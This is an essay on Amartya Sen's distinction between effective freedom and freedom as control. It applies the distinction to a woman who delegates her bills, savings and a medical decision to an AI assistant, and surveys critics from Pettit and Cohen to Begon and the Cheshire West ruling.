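# Effective freedom and freedom as control when decisions are delegated to AI

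## Freedom, capability and handing decisions to an AI

Effective freedom and freedom as control are two ways of judging how free a person is when she delegates decisions. She has effective freedom when outcomes match what she would choose, and do so because she would choose them, even if someone else makes the decisions. She has freedom as control when she makes the deciding choice herself. The distinction comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. The two usually go together in daily life, since someone who picks her own lunch also gets the lunch she would choose. But when she delegates, as people have always done with stockbrokers, secretaries and spouses, she can give up control and keep effective freedom. Delegating to artificial intelligence (AI) could widen this gap considerably, which raises the question of whether a person is as free as before if an AI always does what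 she would have chosen.

This section uses one case to discuss every position on that question. Ruth lets an AI assistant pay her bills, move her savings between accounts, accept and decline appointments, and fill in her insurance claims and hospital forms. Suppose that it always does what Ruth would have chosen if she had gone through the papers herself, and that if she had wanted something different, it would have done that instead. This is a generous assumption, and perhaps no system could meet it, but it means that any objection to the assistant must rest on something other than worse results for Ruth.

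### Functionings and capability

Sen developed his terms while working on poverty and famine, starting from a complaint about how economists measured the standard of living. *The Standard of Living* compares two people. One has a higher income and eats more than the other, but is worse nourished because he has a fast metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen thinks it obvious that the richer man does not have the higher standard of living. For Sen, the life a person leads is what matters, and income and goods are means to it. He calls the things a person manages to do or be, such as being nourished or moving about, her functionings. A subtler example, which he takes from Adam Smith, is appearing in public without shame, which requires more expensive clothes in a rich society than in a poor one.

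Capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve functionings. Sen (1987) formalizes this in *Freedom of Choice* by representing a way of living as a list of functionings (b₁, b₂, …, bₙ), with one entry for nourishment, one for mobility and so on. A person's capability set contains every list within her reach, though she can live only one of them. The set has to contain whole lists, rather than separate functionings, because functionings compete with each other. For example, Ruth may be able to afford either private physiotherapy or a month with her sister, but have no list within reach that contains both.

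In an example of Sen's, two people who own identical bicycles differ greatly in their ability to get about because one of them is disabled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* adds that a person without legs still lacks transport even if she finds the bicycle delightful. So we can't tell what someone can do from the goods she owns or the pleasure she takes in them. We also can't tell from a country's income how long its people can expect to live. Sen cites figures for 1984 in which South Africa had a national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka, with $360 per head, had a life expectancy of 70.

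An AI assistant is like a bicycle in this sense. If Ruth has stiff hands from arthritis and finds forms exhausting, and her bank and hospital both accept instructions from software, an assistant may enable her to get treatments and refunds that she used to let lapse. A neighbour who has the same assistant but whose hospital accepts only paper forms gains much less. Delegation can therefore be a large gain when measured by capability, and anyone who thinks Ruth has lost freedom has to explain what she lost while gaining capability.

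Sen's best-known illustration of why capability matters, over and above functioning, concerns hunger. Mahatma Gandhi fasted in protest against British rule in India. As Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, points out, the fasting Gandhi was no better nourished than a starving famine victim, and an observer who recorded only functionings would write down the same thing for both. But Gandhi could have eaten. The famine victim could not, and that is a difference in capability. Ordinary language marks it too, since to fast is to go hungry when one has the ability to eat. A record of Ruth's life with her assistant has the same limitation. Bills paid on time and appointments kept are functionings, and they might belong to a woman who could have arranged things otherwise or to one who had no say at all. (How much an option is worth to someone who would never have taken it is a harder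 question.)

The political philosopher Susan Okin objected that Sen uses the word "freedom" too broadly. She argued that good health and nourishment are needs, and that if they count as freedoms, the term ends up covering everything of central value to human beings. Sen (2004), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights*, replied that she had conflated functioning and capability. On his account, the freedom is the opportunity to be well nourished, which a person may or may not use, rather than the state of being well nourished. This answers Okin's example, though Sen concedes that how broadly to use the word is open to argument.

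It also leaves open whether Ruth must make the choice herself. *The capability approach* defines capabilities as the doings and beings that people can achieve "if they so choose". This condition is easy to apply to Gandhi, because he made the choice himself. Ruth's assistant gets her the hospital appointment she would have chosen, but she never chooses it. That satisfies the condition if it concerns what she would choose, but not if it requires an act of choice, at least on days when the assistant goes ahead without her.

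### Opportunity and process

Isaiah Berlin, the British historian of ideas, drew a related distinction between negative liberty, the area within which a person can act unobstructed by others, and positive liberty, which he traced to the wish to be one's own master. Qizilbash quotes both definitions in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*. In an address printed in The New York Review of Books, Sen instead takes positive freedom to cover whatever a person can or cannot achieve, everything considered, whatever the cause. A person who cannot walk in the park because he is disabled lacks positive freedom, but nobody has violated his negative freedom. If he cannot walk there because thugs would beat him up, he lacks both. Sen wants to keep both ideas because hindrance by other people is objectionable beyond the loss of the walk. Berlin's positive liberty and Sen's differ considerably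 in Ruth's case. Her assistant clearly adds to what she can achieve, but it is much less clear whether she is her own master while it runs her affairs.

Sen's later distinction between the opportunity aspect and the process aspect of freedom fits her case more closely. The opportunity aspect is what a person is able to achieve, and the process aspect is how the choice comes about and who makes it. Sen illustrates the difference with a woman called Rima, who has thought the matter over and decided to go out for the evening. If authoritarian guardians of society keep her at home and make her polish other people's shoes, both aspects suffer, because others decide for her and choose something she would not have chosen. If the guardians instead order her to go out, she does exactly what she would have done anyway. Sen still finds a violation of her freedom, because going out under orders is different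 from freely choosing to go. The order affects the process aspect first, but Sen adds that her opportunities may suffer too, since a plausible account of opportunity can include having options.

Like Rima on the evening she is ordered to go out, Ruth gets the outcome she would have chosen without choosing it. But Rima's guardians use force and would have sent her out whether or not she liked the idea, whereas Ruth took on her assistant willingly and it acts as it does because she would want it to. Without the coercion and the indifference to the person's wishes, all that remains is that someone or something else made the choice. Sen's example does not isolate that feature, so a reader who is sure that Rima has been wronged may still be unsure about Ruth.

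On Qizilbash's reading of Sen, the process aspect of freedom includes non-interference by others and fair procedures, as well as who decides. A state that imprisons someone without a proper trial wrongs her even if a fair trial would also have sent her to prison. Sen argues that capability cannot adequately account for such wrongs. For example, women tend to live longer than men when both receive the same care. If equal capability to live long were the only concern, one could argue for giving men more medical attention than women with the same health problems. Most people would find that unfair, and Sen thinks the unfairness could reasonably override the gain in equality. He concludes that capability is a good guide to people's opportunities, but that a theory of justice also needs a separate account of processes.

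An assessment of everything Ruth is able to do and be could therefore find that her capability is as large as ever, or larger, after she delegates her decisions. It would not record that she no longer makes them herself. Sen would say that this fact matters and needs a separate assessment.

### Well-being and agency

In his 1984 lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen also separates two things that people may want from their freedom, well-being and agency. He treats them as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. Well-being concerns how her life goes for her. Agency is her pursuit of whatever goals she has reason to value, whether or not they serve her well-being. Gandhi's fast, for example, served his agency even though it was bad for his well-being.

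Each perspective can take in what a person achieves or what she is free to achieve, which gives the four categories that course notes from Pomona College set out as a grid. Ruth pays part of her nephew's college fees out of savings that would otherwise buy her some comfort, and her affairs fill the grid like this:

| | Well-being | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | How well Ruth's life goes for her: her health, her comfort, her company | How far her goals succeed, including her nephew's degree |
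| Freedom | How good a life for herself lies within her reach | Which goals, for herself or for others, she is in a position to bring about |

The two columns would call for different assistants. An assistant that looked after Ruth's well-being would have reason to stop the payments to her nephew, while one that does what she would have chosen keeps paying, even though this leaves her worse off. The running case uses the second kind. It may guess at what she would choose, but it never substitutes its own idea of what is good for her. Without that stipulation, the case would become a dispute about paternalism, which is easier to object to.

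The word "agency" is still somewhat loose. Qizilbash notes that Sen, in his later book *Development as Freedom*, draws on a medieval contrast between the agent and the patient, and writes of people who shape their own destiny. A patient is someone to whom things happen. If Ruth's goals all succeed while she does very little, she scores highly on agency achievement but still looks rather like a patient. People who agree about everything else in her case can still disagree about whether agency requires her goals to succeed through her own activity.

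### Three ways to use the assistant

AI agents already do parts of the job of Ruth's assistant. These are systems that take a goal and work through the steps using tools such as a web browser or an email account. (The term is unrelated to agency in Sen's sense.) Firms use them to write and test software and answer customers, and private users have them search, fill in forms and place orders. The user can often decide beforehand which steps need her approval, and the answer to the question about freedom may well depend on what she decides.

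A single decision can affect all three parts of Ruth's affairs. The hospital offers her an earlier date for a knee operation. To accept, she has to send back a form, cancel a week with her sister and move money out of savings to pay for physiotherapy.

Under delegation by instruction, the assistant tells Ruth about the offer and its costs and asks what she wants. She decides to accept. The assistant then returns the form, cancels the week and moves the money. This saves her an afternoon of work and leaves the decision to her, although the assistant selected what to tell her.

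Under delegation with a veto, the assistant predicts that Ruth would accept, and it accepts for her. It records what it does, and she can inspect the record and reverse any action. If she never checks the record, the decision stands.

Under delegation without a veto, the assistant makes the same prediction and takes the same steps, but Ruth cannot reverse them. She may learn of the operation from her diary. Her preferences still govern what happens, because the assistant would have declined if she were the sort of person who would decline.

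In every version, Ruth has the same operation on the same day, and the same sum leaves her account. When she moves from giving instructions to holding a veto, she no longer makes the choice but can still overrule it. Removing the veto takes away that power too. In practice, having a veto can differ little from lacking one, because a right to reverse a decision is little use to someone who finds out too late. A transfer between Ruth's own accounts is easy to undo a month later, but a hospital slot that she gives back may go to another patient within the hour. In the running case, therefore, a veto means that Ruth can see what the assistant has done while there is still time to undo it.

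## Sen's case that getting what one would have chosen is a kind of freedom

Sen came to this idea through a theorem he proved in 1970, well before he wrote about capability. The theorem belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a society can turn many people's preferences into one decision. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) lists among the field's questions how to accommodate people's rights and liberties while giving their preferences enough recognition. The theorem, which economists call the liberal paradox, shows that even a very small amount of liberty can conflict with giving people what they all prefer.

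### The liberal paradox

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, states the theorem in words. Sen proved that no rule for turning individual preferences into a consistent and complete ranking of the states society could be in can meet three conditions at once. The rule must work whatever people prefer. If everybody prefers one state to another, the rule must rank that state higher. And it must respect a minimum of liberalism, by making at least two people "decisive" over matters in their own personal sphere.

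Sen illustrated the clash with two men and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt the other man, who enjoys that sort of thing. The other man would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. If each man decides whether he himself reads the book, the prude leaves it alone and the other man reads it. Yet both would prefer the prude to read it, and a rule that followed this shared preference would override the prude's choice about his own reading.

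The rule in this story turns preferences into a ranking, and nobody has to pick up the book or put it down. Calling the prude decisive about his reading therefore means only that the ranking must agree with his own on that matter. Several critics thought this had little to do with liberty. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people exercise their rights by acting, which fixes some features of the world, and that a society can only rank the options that remain. On this view, the prude settles the matter by leaving the book shut. The economist Robert Sugden counts himself among these critics in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985). Sen had replied to them in a 1983 article, *Liberty and Social Choice*, but Sugden considered his defence careful but unsuccessful. Whoever was right about the theorem, Sen now had to explain what he meant by "decisive".

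### Direct and indirect decisiveness

Suppose a matter can go one of two ways, A or B. A person is directly decisive if she chooses between A and B and her choice settles it. She is indirectly decisive if someone else acts but what she would have chosen, given the choice, settles it. On Pettit's reading, Sen thinks either is enough for her to be free in the matter. A woman who orders her own lunch is free on this account, and so is her late friend if the woman orders the dish she knows her friend would have chosen.

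Sen held that the paradox arises whichever kind of decisiveness one has in mind. If so, his theorem did not depend on indirect decisiveness, and he could have accepted his critics' definition. He still defended indirect decisiveness as part of liberty. Social choice theory, he wrote, "compares what emerges with what a person would have chosen", whether or not she does the choosing.

Sen's terms took about a decade to settle. In *Liberty as Control*, Sen (1982) appraised the view that liberty is control, and a year later he was calling the alternative "indirect liberty". Fröhlich (2013), in *Reflexões sobre a liberdade*, finds a contrast between freedom as power and freedom as control in Sen's Dewey Lectures on well-being and agency, published in 1985. By *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen was calling the two ideas effective freedom and freedom as control.

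On Fröhlich's account, power depends on whether a person gets the results she would choose, while control depends on whether she commands the process, successfully or not. A person can therefore have either without the other. Suppose that Ruth, before she had her assistant, filled in an insurance claim, made every decision herself and posted it a day after the deadline. She had full control but did not get the result she would have chosen.

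Pettit takes a preference to be a disposition to choose, and he assumes that what someone "would have chosen" must reflect a disposition she has now. Almost anyone would choose almost anything under some imagined circumstances, such as after enough pressure or with a different character, but acting on such choices would give no power to the person as she is.

A disposition also covers a range of cases. Ruth would normally take an earlier date for her knee operation, but not if her sister were ill that week. Anyone following her preference has to follow this whole pattern, including when she would give way to other people.

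On Pettit's reading of Sen, capability does not require an act of choice. A person has the capability to be well nourished if her preference determines whether she is, even if other people feed her.

### The patient and the police

Sen's main example is an unconscious patient who would have chosen to go without a certain treatment. Her doctors leave it out, although they think that this lowers her chance of recovery. The doctors control the decision, since she could not stop them from giving her the treatment. But Sen concludes that her indirect liberty is well served, because she gets what she would have chosen. "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate", he writes.

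The conclusion is easiest to accept if we imagine a second hospital, where the doctors know about the same wish but give the treatment anyway. Neither patient has any control, so if liberty consisted only of control, both would have the same amount of it. We would then have to describe what the second hospital did wrong in some other way, perhaps as disrespect or a breach of duty. Sen can say, more naturally, that the second hospital violated the patient's liberty.

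Someone who thinks that liberty is control can reply that if the patient left written instructions, she chose in advance and the doctors merely carry out her choice. The version in the Dewey Lectures, as Fröhlich retells it, makes this reply harder because the patient need not have left any instructions. The doctors offer her guardian two treatments. One promises a quicker and surer recovery, but researchers developed it by experimenting on live animals, which the patient rejects on ethical grounds. The guardian infers from her convictions that she would choose the other treatment, and picks it. This increases her freedom as an agent, even though it reduces her well-being. Serving someone's indirect liberty may therefore mean doing what one believes is bad for her.

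Still, the patient cannot choose, so nobody takes a choice away from her. The example gives us a reason to follow what people would have chosen when they cannot choose for themselves. It does not show that this would be just as good if the patient were awake, as Ruth is, and the doctors only wanted to save her the trouble of answering.

Sen's other example involves someone who is awake. He does not want anyone to mug him, and the police serve his liberty by preventing street crime, but "the control here is exercised not by me, but by the police", who decide where to patrol and whom to arrest. He would choose to walk home unharmed, and he does. On Sen's view, he would have less liberty in a city where the police ignored muggers, even though he doesn't direct the police in either city.

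It is less obvious that he walks home unharmed *because* he would choose to. The police have never heard of him, and if he came to want street fights, they would still break them up. Pettit answers that citizens share an interest in not being attacked and would openly acknowledge it. If the police act because citizens have this interest, and would have to change what they do if it stopped serving that interest, then each citizen's preference has some control over how the police act.

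I think this answer works only up to a point.

 

Pettit answers that each citizen shares in a collective hold over the police, though he calls the similar hold that citizens have over a democratic government very modest. Ruth's assistant is more like the doctors, who follow what the particular patient would choose, than the police, who follow what people in general would choose.

### Why a match is not enough

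In *Inequality Reexamined*, Sen holds that a person has effective freedom only if whoever controls the outcome acts in line with what the person would choose, and does so because the person would choose it. Pettit states the same condition in terms of preference, requiring that "my preference is satisfied because it is my preference".

This condition rules out luck. If the hospital had run out of the drug that the patient objected to, she would go without it, as she would have chosen, but she would have gone without it whatever she wanted. The condition also rules out mere agreement. A doctor who withholds the treatment because he thinks it useless does what the patient wants, but not because she wants it. Similarly, if Ruth's assistant booked a physiotherapist because the clinic paid the assistant's makers a commission, and Ruth happened to like that clinic best, the booking would match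 her choice without following from it.

Pettit points out that matches of this kind may even be routine. A long record of good results therefore cannot establish that Ruth has effective freedom. If her tastes were ordinary, an assistant that treated all its users alike would produce the same record as one that followed her preferences. Their choices would differ only when she wanted something unusual, such as keeping the week with her sister and waiting months longer for her knee.

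Standard consumer theory ignores this difference. Sen explains in his 1987 lecture that the theory treats a consumer as no worse off if she loses every option except the one she was going to pick. He objects that she may still be less free than before. If the hospital had planned to operate on the early date regardless of anyone's reply, Ruth would have had the same operation, but not because she would have chosen it.

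The condition is less strict about motives, at least as Pettit develops it. A stockbroker may follow a client's wishes because she tells him what they are, or because she will dismiss him if he guesses wrong. He may even be looking after another client with the same tastes, provided that the first client accepts this only because it gets her what she wants, and would change the arrangement if it stopped doing so. Pettit calls this virtual control, because she would step in if things went wrong even though her preference does not actively guide the broker. In the later *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009), Pettit treats the contrast between active and virtual control as independent of the one between direct and indirect control, and suggests that it ought to appeal to Sen. Ruth has something like virtual control when she holds a veto that she rarely uses.

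Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, reads Sen differently. She takes effective freedom to mean that the world coincidentally conforms to a person's will, and the political philosopher G. A. Cohen had already charged that Sen often mistook coincidence for freedom. This may be fair to some of Sen's examples, but it leaves out his condition. With that condition, Begon's view is closer to Sen's than it looks. She holds that freedom requires control, but she thinks a person has control when their preferences determine the outcome, even if they make no choice. Her example is an unconscious patient who receives the treatment she prefers because she prefers it.

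### Nobody can hold every lever

Sen also has a practical argument. In a remark Begon quotes, he says it is "often very hard, if not impossible" to give each person all the levers of control over her own life. Fröhlich illustrates this with a safe street. Many people have to act in the right way before one person can walk down it without fear, and she cannot direct them all. The same is true of clean water and of the bank software that carries Ruth's payments.

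Sen thinks that people's freedom depends a great deal on whether those who run the waterworks serve them well or badly. If freedom were only control, this would make no difference to their freedom, and people in a complex society would be unfree with respect to most of what keeps them alive. In a 1993 reply to Cohen, Sen wrote that a person's freedom to live as she would like may be "enormously helped by the choice of others", and he takes the same view of public action that rids a region of malaria.

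In his 1987 lecture, Sen gives figures that suggest how much other people's decisions can matter. Between 1901 and 1960, life expectancy in England and Wales rose fastest in the two decades that included the world wars. It rose by about 6.5 years between 1911 and 1921, and by 6.5 years for men and 7 for women between 1941 and 1951. No other decade added much more than four years. Sen credits the planned distribution of food and medical care, though antibiotics must also have helped in the 1940s. A shopper with a ration book had less say over her meals but, if Sen is right about the cause, a better chance of a long life. Life expectancy strictly measures an achievement, but Sen treats the rise as a gain in freedom because people who can live longer typically choose to.

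But these figures are better evidence of opportunity than of effective freedom. Sen himself says the government was anxious to keep the population well fed and fit during the wars. People got what they would have chosen, but it is not clear that they got it because they would have chosen it, since an official can give people what they want for years while aiming at something else.

Pettit describes some ways to tie officials more closely to what people want. Officials may fear how the public will react if they ignore its preferences. Campaigners may press the case of people like themselves, including many who never campaign. And the law may make those who govern bear the harsh effects of their own rules along with everyone else. A citizen who does nothing can have some influence through all of these, as long as she accepts them because they serve her preferences. Without them, a person may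 be well looked after but lack effective freedom.

Begon grants that nobody can have all the levers of control, but concludes that public policy should still promote access to them. Ruth's case gives some support to both sides. She cannot direct the police, but she can answer a letter about her knee. With stiff hands and limited time, however, she cannot answer every letter, check every bill and watch every account. She therefore has a good reason to delegate many of her decisions, but it does not follow that she should delegate the one about her operation.

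### What Ruth keeps and what she gives up

Sen's view still allows a strong case that Ruth keeps all her effective freedom, even if she delegates the decision without a veto. The assistant accepts the earlier date for her operation, as Ruth would have done. If her sister had been ill, or if Ruth had dreaded the operation more than she does, the assistant would have declined. Nobody pays it to fill the slot. The outcome matches what she would choose because she would choose it, and it would also have matched if she had wanted something else. A veto would let her correct the assistant's mistakes, but we are assuming it makes none.

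Ruth's position also compares well with those in Sen's examples. Unlike the police, who respond to citizens in general, the assistant responds to Ruth in particular. Ruth also chose to take on the assistant, while Sen's patient never asked anyone to decide for her. If the patient's liberty is well served, it is hard to see how Sen could deny that Ruth's is too, at least in the same indirect sense.

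She may even have more effective freedom than before. When she let refunds lapse because the forms exhausted her, she had control but did not get the money she would have chosen to claim. This assumes that her preference is the one she would have had after going through the papers, not the one she showed by leaving them in a drawer. Someone who thinks leaving them there was her real choice will see a smaller gain.

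Sen allows that a person's freedom as control may be limited or absent while her effective freedom is intact. Ruth has limited control over the operation if she can only veto it, and none if she cannot. But in his reply to Cohen, as Begon quotes it, Sen calls active choice "an important component of living freely". So if Ruth first learns of her operation from her diary, Sen can say that she got what she would have chosen, and for the right reason, and still count the missing choice as a loss of freedom.

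## The view that freedom requires controlling the choice oneself

Sen treats making one's own choices as one part of living freely, so a person who loses it may still keep a good deal of freedom. His critics think that if someone else settles a matter, the person concerned was not free in that matter, even if she is fortunate in the result. Nozick and Sugden reached this view by thinking about rights, Cohen by thinking about what makes a life go well, and Begon by asking what governments should secure for their citizens. Their reasons matter for Ruth because Begon ends up much closer to Sen than the others do.

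### Rights as choices

Nozick objected to the liberal paradox that people exercise their rights by acting, and that society can rank only the options that remain. Sen's rule had to rank three states: the prude reads *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the other man reads it, or nobody does. If the prude has a right to decide about his own reading, he leaves the book shut, which rules out the state in which he reads it. The other man then reads it, which rules out the state in which nobody does. Only one state remains, so the rule has nothing to rank. Both men would have preferred the prude to read the book instead of the other man, but the prude's choice had already ruled that out.

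This changes how we test whether anyone has violated the prude's liberty. Sen compares what happened with what the prude would have chosen, while Nozick asks what the prude was able to settle. Suppose that his wife hides the book before he sees it because she knows he would choose not to read it. His indirect liberty is intact, but on Nozick's account she has made a decision that was his to make. Or suppose that he mistakes the book for a different one and reads three chapters before he notices. He would never have chosen to read them if he had known what they were, but on Nozick's account he was exercising his right throughout.

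Part of the paradox remains, because the two men still end up with one result when there is another they both prefer. This helps to explain why Sen thought his theorem survived under his critics' definition. But nobody now needs a rule that overrides either man. If they regret the result, they can strike a bargain about who reads the book.

Sen's 1983 defence relied on the examples of the unconscious patient and the police, but Sugden answered that the theorem still rests on a misleading characterization of liberty. The police example is fairly easy to reconcile with Sugden's view. The man walking home chooses his own route, and a mugger would stop him from following it, so the police protect his control over his walk even though he does not control them. The patient is a harder case because she is not making any choice that her doctors could protect. A defender of control has to say that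 the doctors respect her, or do their duty to her, without serving her liberty.

Another problem with treating freedom only as a right to settle things is that people can hold such a right and be unable to use it. When Ruth's refunds used to lapse, she had every right to the money and nobody was stopping her from claiming it, but her stiff hands and a drawer full of forms got in the way. She lacked the practical ability to claim the refunds, which Sen's idea of capability takes into account. Cohen, who also thinks that freedom requires control, agrees with Sen that such abilities matter.

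### Midfare and athleticism

Cohen accepted Sen's argument that neither a person's goods nor her pleasure shows how well she is doing. In 1993 he coined the word "midfare" for what lies between them. In the definition Pettit quotes, midfare consists of the states that goods produce in a person, which explain how much utility she has. Ruth's artificial knee would be a good, her relief would be utility, and both her ability to climb the stairs and her climbing them would be midfare.

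Sen had called this middle ground capability, which suggests that what matters is what people can do with goods. Cohen's counterexample was a baby being fed. The milk gives the baby pleasure, but the main reason for feeding it is nourishment, and the baby is nourished without exercising any capability. Adults benefit in the same passive way from sunshine, a nutrient drip or living in a place without malaria. In Begon's summary, midfare includes capabilities, the functionings people achieve by using them, and the functionings people receive without taking part.

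Cohen argued that Sen neglected passive benefits and so gave an "athletic" account of well-being, as if things improved a person's life only when she had exerted herself to get them. He thought Sen used "capability" in two senses. The word covered everything between goods and utility when Sen argued against looking only at either of them, but it implied freedom and activity when he drew his conclusions. Pettit thinks the charge would be damaging if it were accurate. He compares the life it describes to a holiday of early rising, hard walking and brisk swimming, with no lounging.

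Sen replied that "athleticism was never intended". He also complained that midfare fails to distinguish a rich person who fasts from a poor person who starves. Begon finds this complaint uncharitable, because midfare includes the ability to eat as well as the nourishment. Pettit defends Sen by arguing that he values decisive preference rather than decisive choice, and that a preference can be decisive without any effort by the person. This answers the complaint about effort, but it fits the baby less well, since a newborn hardly has a preference about its nourishment and still benefits from it. Cohen seems right about that, and Sen can agree without changing his account of freedom.

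Cohen returned to Sen's ideas in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), a review of *Inequality Reexamined*. In a passage that Begon quotes, he says the successful exercise of freedom is valuable both because the world conforms to a person's will and because she herself brings this about. He allows that it sometimes does not matter much who brings it about, and that we may welcome a world that merely happens to suit us. But he reserves the term "real freedom" for genuine control over one's life. Cohen could therefore be glad that Ruth's bills get paid and still deny that this makes her freer.

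### Is freedom from malaria a freedom?

Suppose engineers drain a marsh and the mosquitoes die out. A villager who never heard of the scheme stops falling ill. Sen would call this a gain in her freedom. Cohen thinks this use of the word is too broad, because she neither chose the change in her surroundings nor could have controlled it.

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti sided with Sen in a 2005 article, *Endorsement and Freedom in Amartya Sen's Capability Approach*. As Begon reports her argument, malaria makes people ill whatever they choose, so removing it gives them an opportunity they lacked. Olsaretti also finds it implausible that a government should aim to give people control over whether there is malaria, rather than to eradicate it.

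Begon agrees with Cohen about the word "freedom" but thinks the wording matters less than he supposes. A healthy villager can work, travel and make plans, and she controls those things. Similarly, someone who no longer fears starvation can leave a job she hates. A government that cares only about control therefore has good reason to drain the marsh. Begon adds that people's surroundings do not fully determine whether they catch malaria. Drugs and nets can protect people in a malarial region, and someone with enough money can leave a healthy region and catch malaria elsewhere.

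Cohen also objected that in many of Sen's examples, preferences are satisfied by coincidence. Pettit declines to defend Sen against the objection as a whole, but argues that a preference can be satisfied because it is the person's own, as when citizens have some control over their police.

Draining the marsh does not pass this test so easily. If the villager had wanted to keep the mosquitoes, the engineers would have drained the marsh anyway. If all the villagers had wanted to keep them, officials who answered to the village might have called off the work. With such officials, she has a small share in the village's control over them. She would have no such share if the engineers worked for a foreign charity that consulted nobody. She gains the same opportunities either way, but Pettit's reply shows at most that some programmes against malaria also give people effective freedom.

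Cohen's charge does not apply to Ruth's assistant, which by assumption would have acted differently if her preference had been different. A critic who denies that Ruth is free has to say that freedom requires her to make the choice herself, even if her preference reliably determines the outcome.

### Endorsement instead of control

Olsaretti gives another reason to care about choice, without making control part of what freedom means. In Begon's summary, she argues that a valuable functioning improves a person's life only if that person endorses it. People are most likely to endorse what they have freely chosen, and they are better placed to choose a functioning freely if they are also free to go without it. Governments should therefore offer people capabilities rather than impose functionings on them, even if well-being is all that ultimately matters. For example, a woman who attends evening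 classes because she wants to gets more from them than one whom officials force to attend.

Olsaretti's notion of endorsement requires only that nobody forces the functioning on the person, who need not have actively chosen it. Begon objects that a person could then endorse something as a result of hypnosis or brainwashing. She also objects that the argument makes free choice valuable only as a means to endorsement, so the reason for letting people choose would disappear if someone found a more effective way to get them to endorse the right things.

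Olsaretti considered a version of this objection and replied that we lack the information to identify when force would eventually produce endorsement. Begon calls this scant protection because it rules out paternalism only while would-be paternalists are badly informed.

The reply looks weaker still in a case like Ruth's. Her assistant knows what she would choose, and it could presumably work out what she would come to endorse if someone pushed her into it. We have stipulated that it never uses such knowledge to override her, but on Olsaretti's argument it would have no principled reason not to. But if endorsement is what matters, Ruth loses very little by delegating, since she is glad of the operation when she finds it in her diary and nobody forced it on her.

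### Control as an aim of public policy

Begon thinks that Cohen has confused the question of what makes a person's life go well with the question of what a just government should try to give people. Passive benefits plainly count towards a person's well-being. But she argues that a just government should try to give people control over the central parts of their lives, even where this does not produce the most well-being. Capability as an aim of policy can therefore be "athletic" even though a baby benefits from being fed.

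Begon holds this view mainly because she opposes paternalism. By her definition, someone acts paternalistically if he interferes with another person's autonomous choices because he distrusts her ability to judge her own interests and thinks his own judgement is better. Forced sterilization may deprive a woman of children she wants, but Begon thinks it also insults her by treating her as unable to decide for herself. She accepts the same operation if the woman chooses it. Begon therefore does not require people to keep every option open, and she allows them to give up control permanently, provided they make that decision themselves.

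She claims that control is a coherent and attractive aim for people who already value autonomy, and says she is not trying to convince those who care only about well-being. Her claim is more modest than Cohen's claim about what real freedom is, and it is easier to defend.

#### What counts as a person's own choice

Begon holds that a person has control when her choices or preferences determine the outcome and were formed in the right way. She takes her conditions for this from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of voluntary choice. The person should be free from coercion, know the relevant facts, be in a clear emotional state, and have considered the matter carefully without mistaken reasoning. Begon links this to planning one's life and reflecting critically on the plan. She adds two conditions from Pettit. The person's preference must prevail whichever option it favours, and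 this must not depend on goodwill that someone could withdraw.

Begon accepts the case of the unconscious patient, which shows that she considers a person's preferences enough. She therefore cannot object to Ruth's assistant merely because Ruth did not make the choice. Nozick and Sugden differ from her in holding that a person exercises a right by choosing.

But Begon's conditions on how a preference forms may give her a different objection. Ruth has thought about her electricity bill often enough to know that she wants to pay it. She may never have weighed an earlier operation against a week with her sister. The assistant works out what she would conclude if she did, so it follows the result of careful thought that never took place. Begon does not discuss this case. If Ruth must actually have done the thinking, the assistant gives her control over the bill but perhaps not over the operation.

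#### Shared surroundings

Nobody can have individual control over whether there is malaria in her region, since that would take control away from all her neighbours. Begon argues that the group should decide instead, with everyone's preferences counting equally. She calls the power to do this a collective capability. Olsaretti thought it absurd to give people control over whether there is malaria, but Begon accepts giving them collective control over it. She thinks even a plainly beneficial programme should have democratic approval.

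Begon imagines a benevolent ruler who sets up schools and hospitals and then hands them over to a body he cannot influence. His subjects no longer depend on his favour. But they had no say in whether to have these services or what form they should take, so Begon thinks they lack an important kind of freedom.

She sets three conditions on group decisions. The group should consist of the people affected, the matter should necessarily affect them together, and individuals should keep as much control as possible over the central parts of their lives. She compares two vaccines against serious but rarely fatal diseases, both of which work only if most people take them. One has no side effects, and she thinks a majority may make it compulsory. The other makes about half of those who take it infertile. A majority probably could not make that one compulsory, because it would remove some people's control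 over whether to have children.

One objection is that a single vote among millions gives a citizen hardly any control. Begon replies that the purpose of control is to ensure that governments treat people with respect, rather than to get each of them the result she wants. On this view, losing a vote is no insult, but a government that decides what is good for people without asking anyone insults them all, including those who would have agreed. This is a good argument for voting, but it weakens the case for calling the result freedom as control, because the outvoted citizen's preference did not determine anything. She took part in a fair procedure, which Sen would place under the process aspect of freedom.

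### Contented people and the law

UK courts have had to decide whether people can be deprived of liberty while living in a way that suits them. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects people from being deprived of liberty without a lawful procedure and entitles detained people to a speedy court review. The UK Supreme Court's *P v Cheshire West and Chester Council* (2014) concerned three people who lacked the mental capacity to decide where to live.

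Two of them were sisters with learning disabilities, whom the court called MIG and MEG. MIG was very attached to the foster mother she lived with, and she attended college every day. She never tried to leave home by herself, but her carers would have restrained her if she had. MEG lived in a residential home, where she sometimes needed physical restraint and took tranquillizers. The third, P, was a man with cerebral palsy and Down's syndrome. He lived in a staffed bungalow and often went out with a carer.

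The judges found a deprivation of liberty in all three cases, unanimously for P and by four votes to three for the sisters. They did so because each person was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave, regardless of whether they objected, how normal their homes were or why the authorities had placed them there. Lady Hale wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage," in a passage quoted by the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy. The three dissenting judges thought that nobody using ordinary language would say that people living happily in a domestic setting had lost their liberty.

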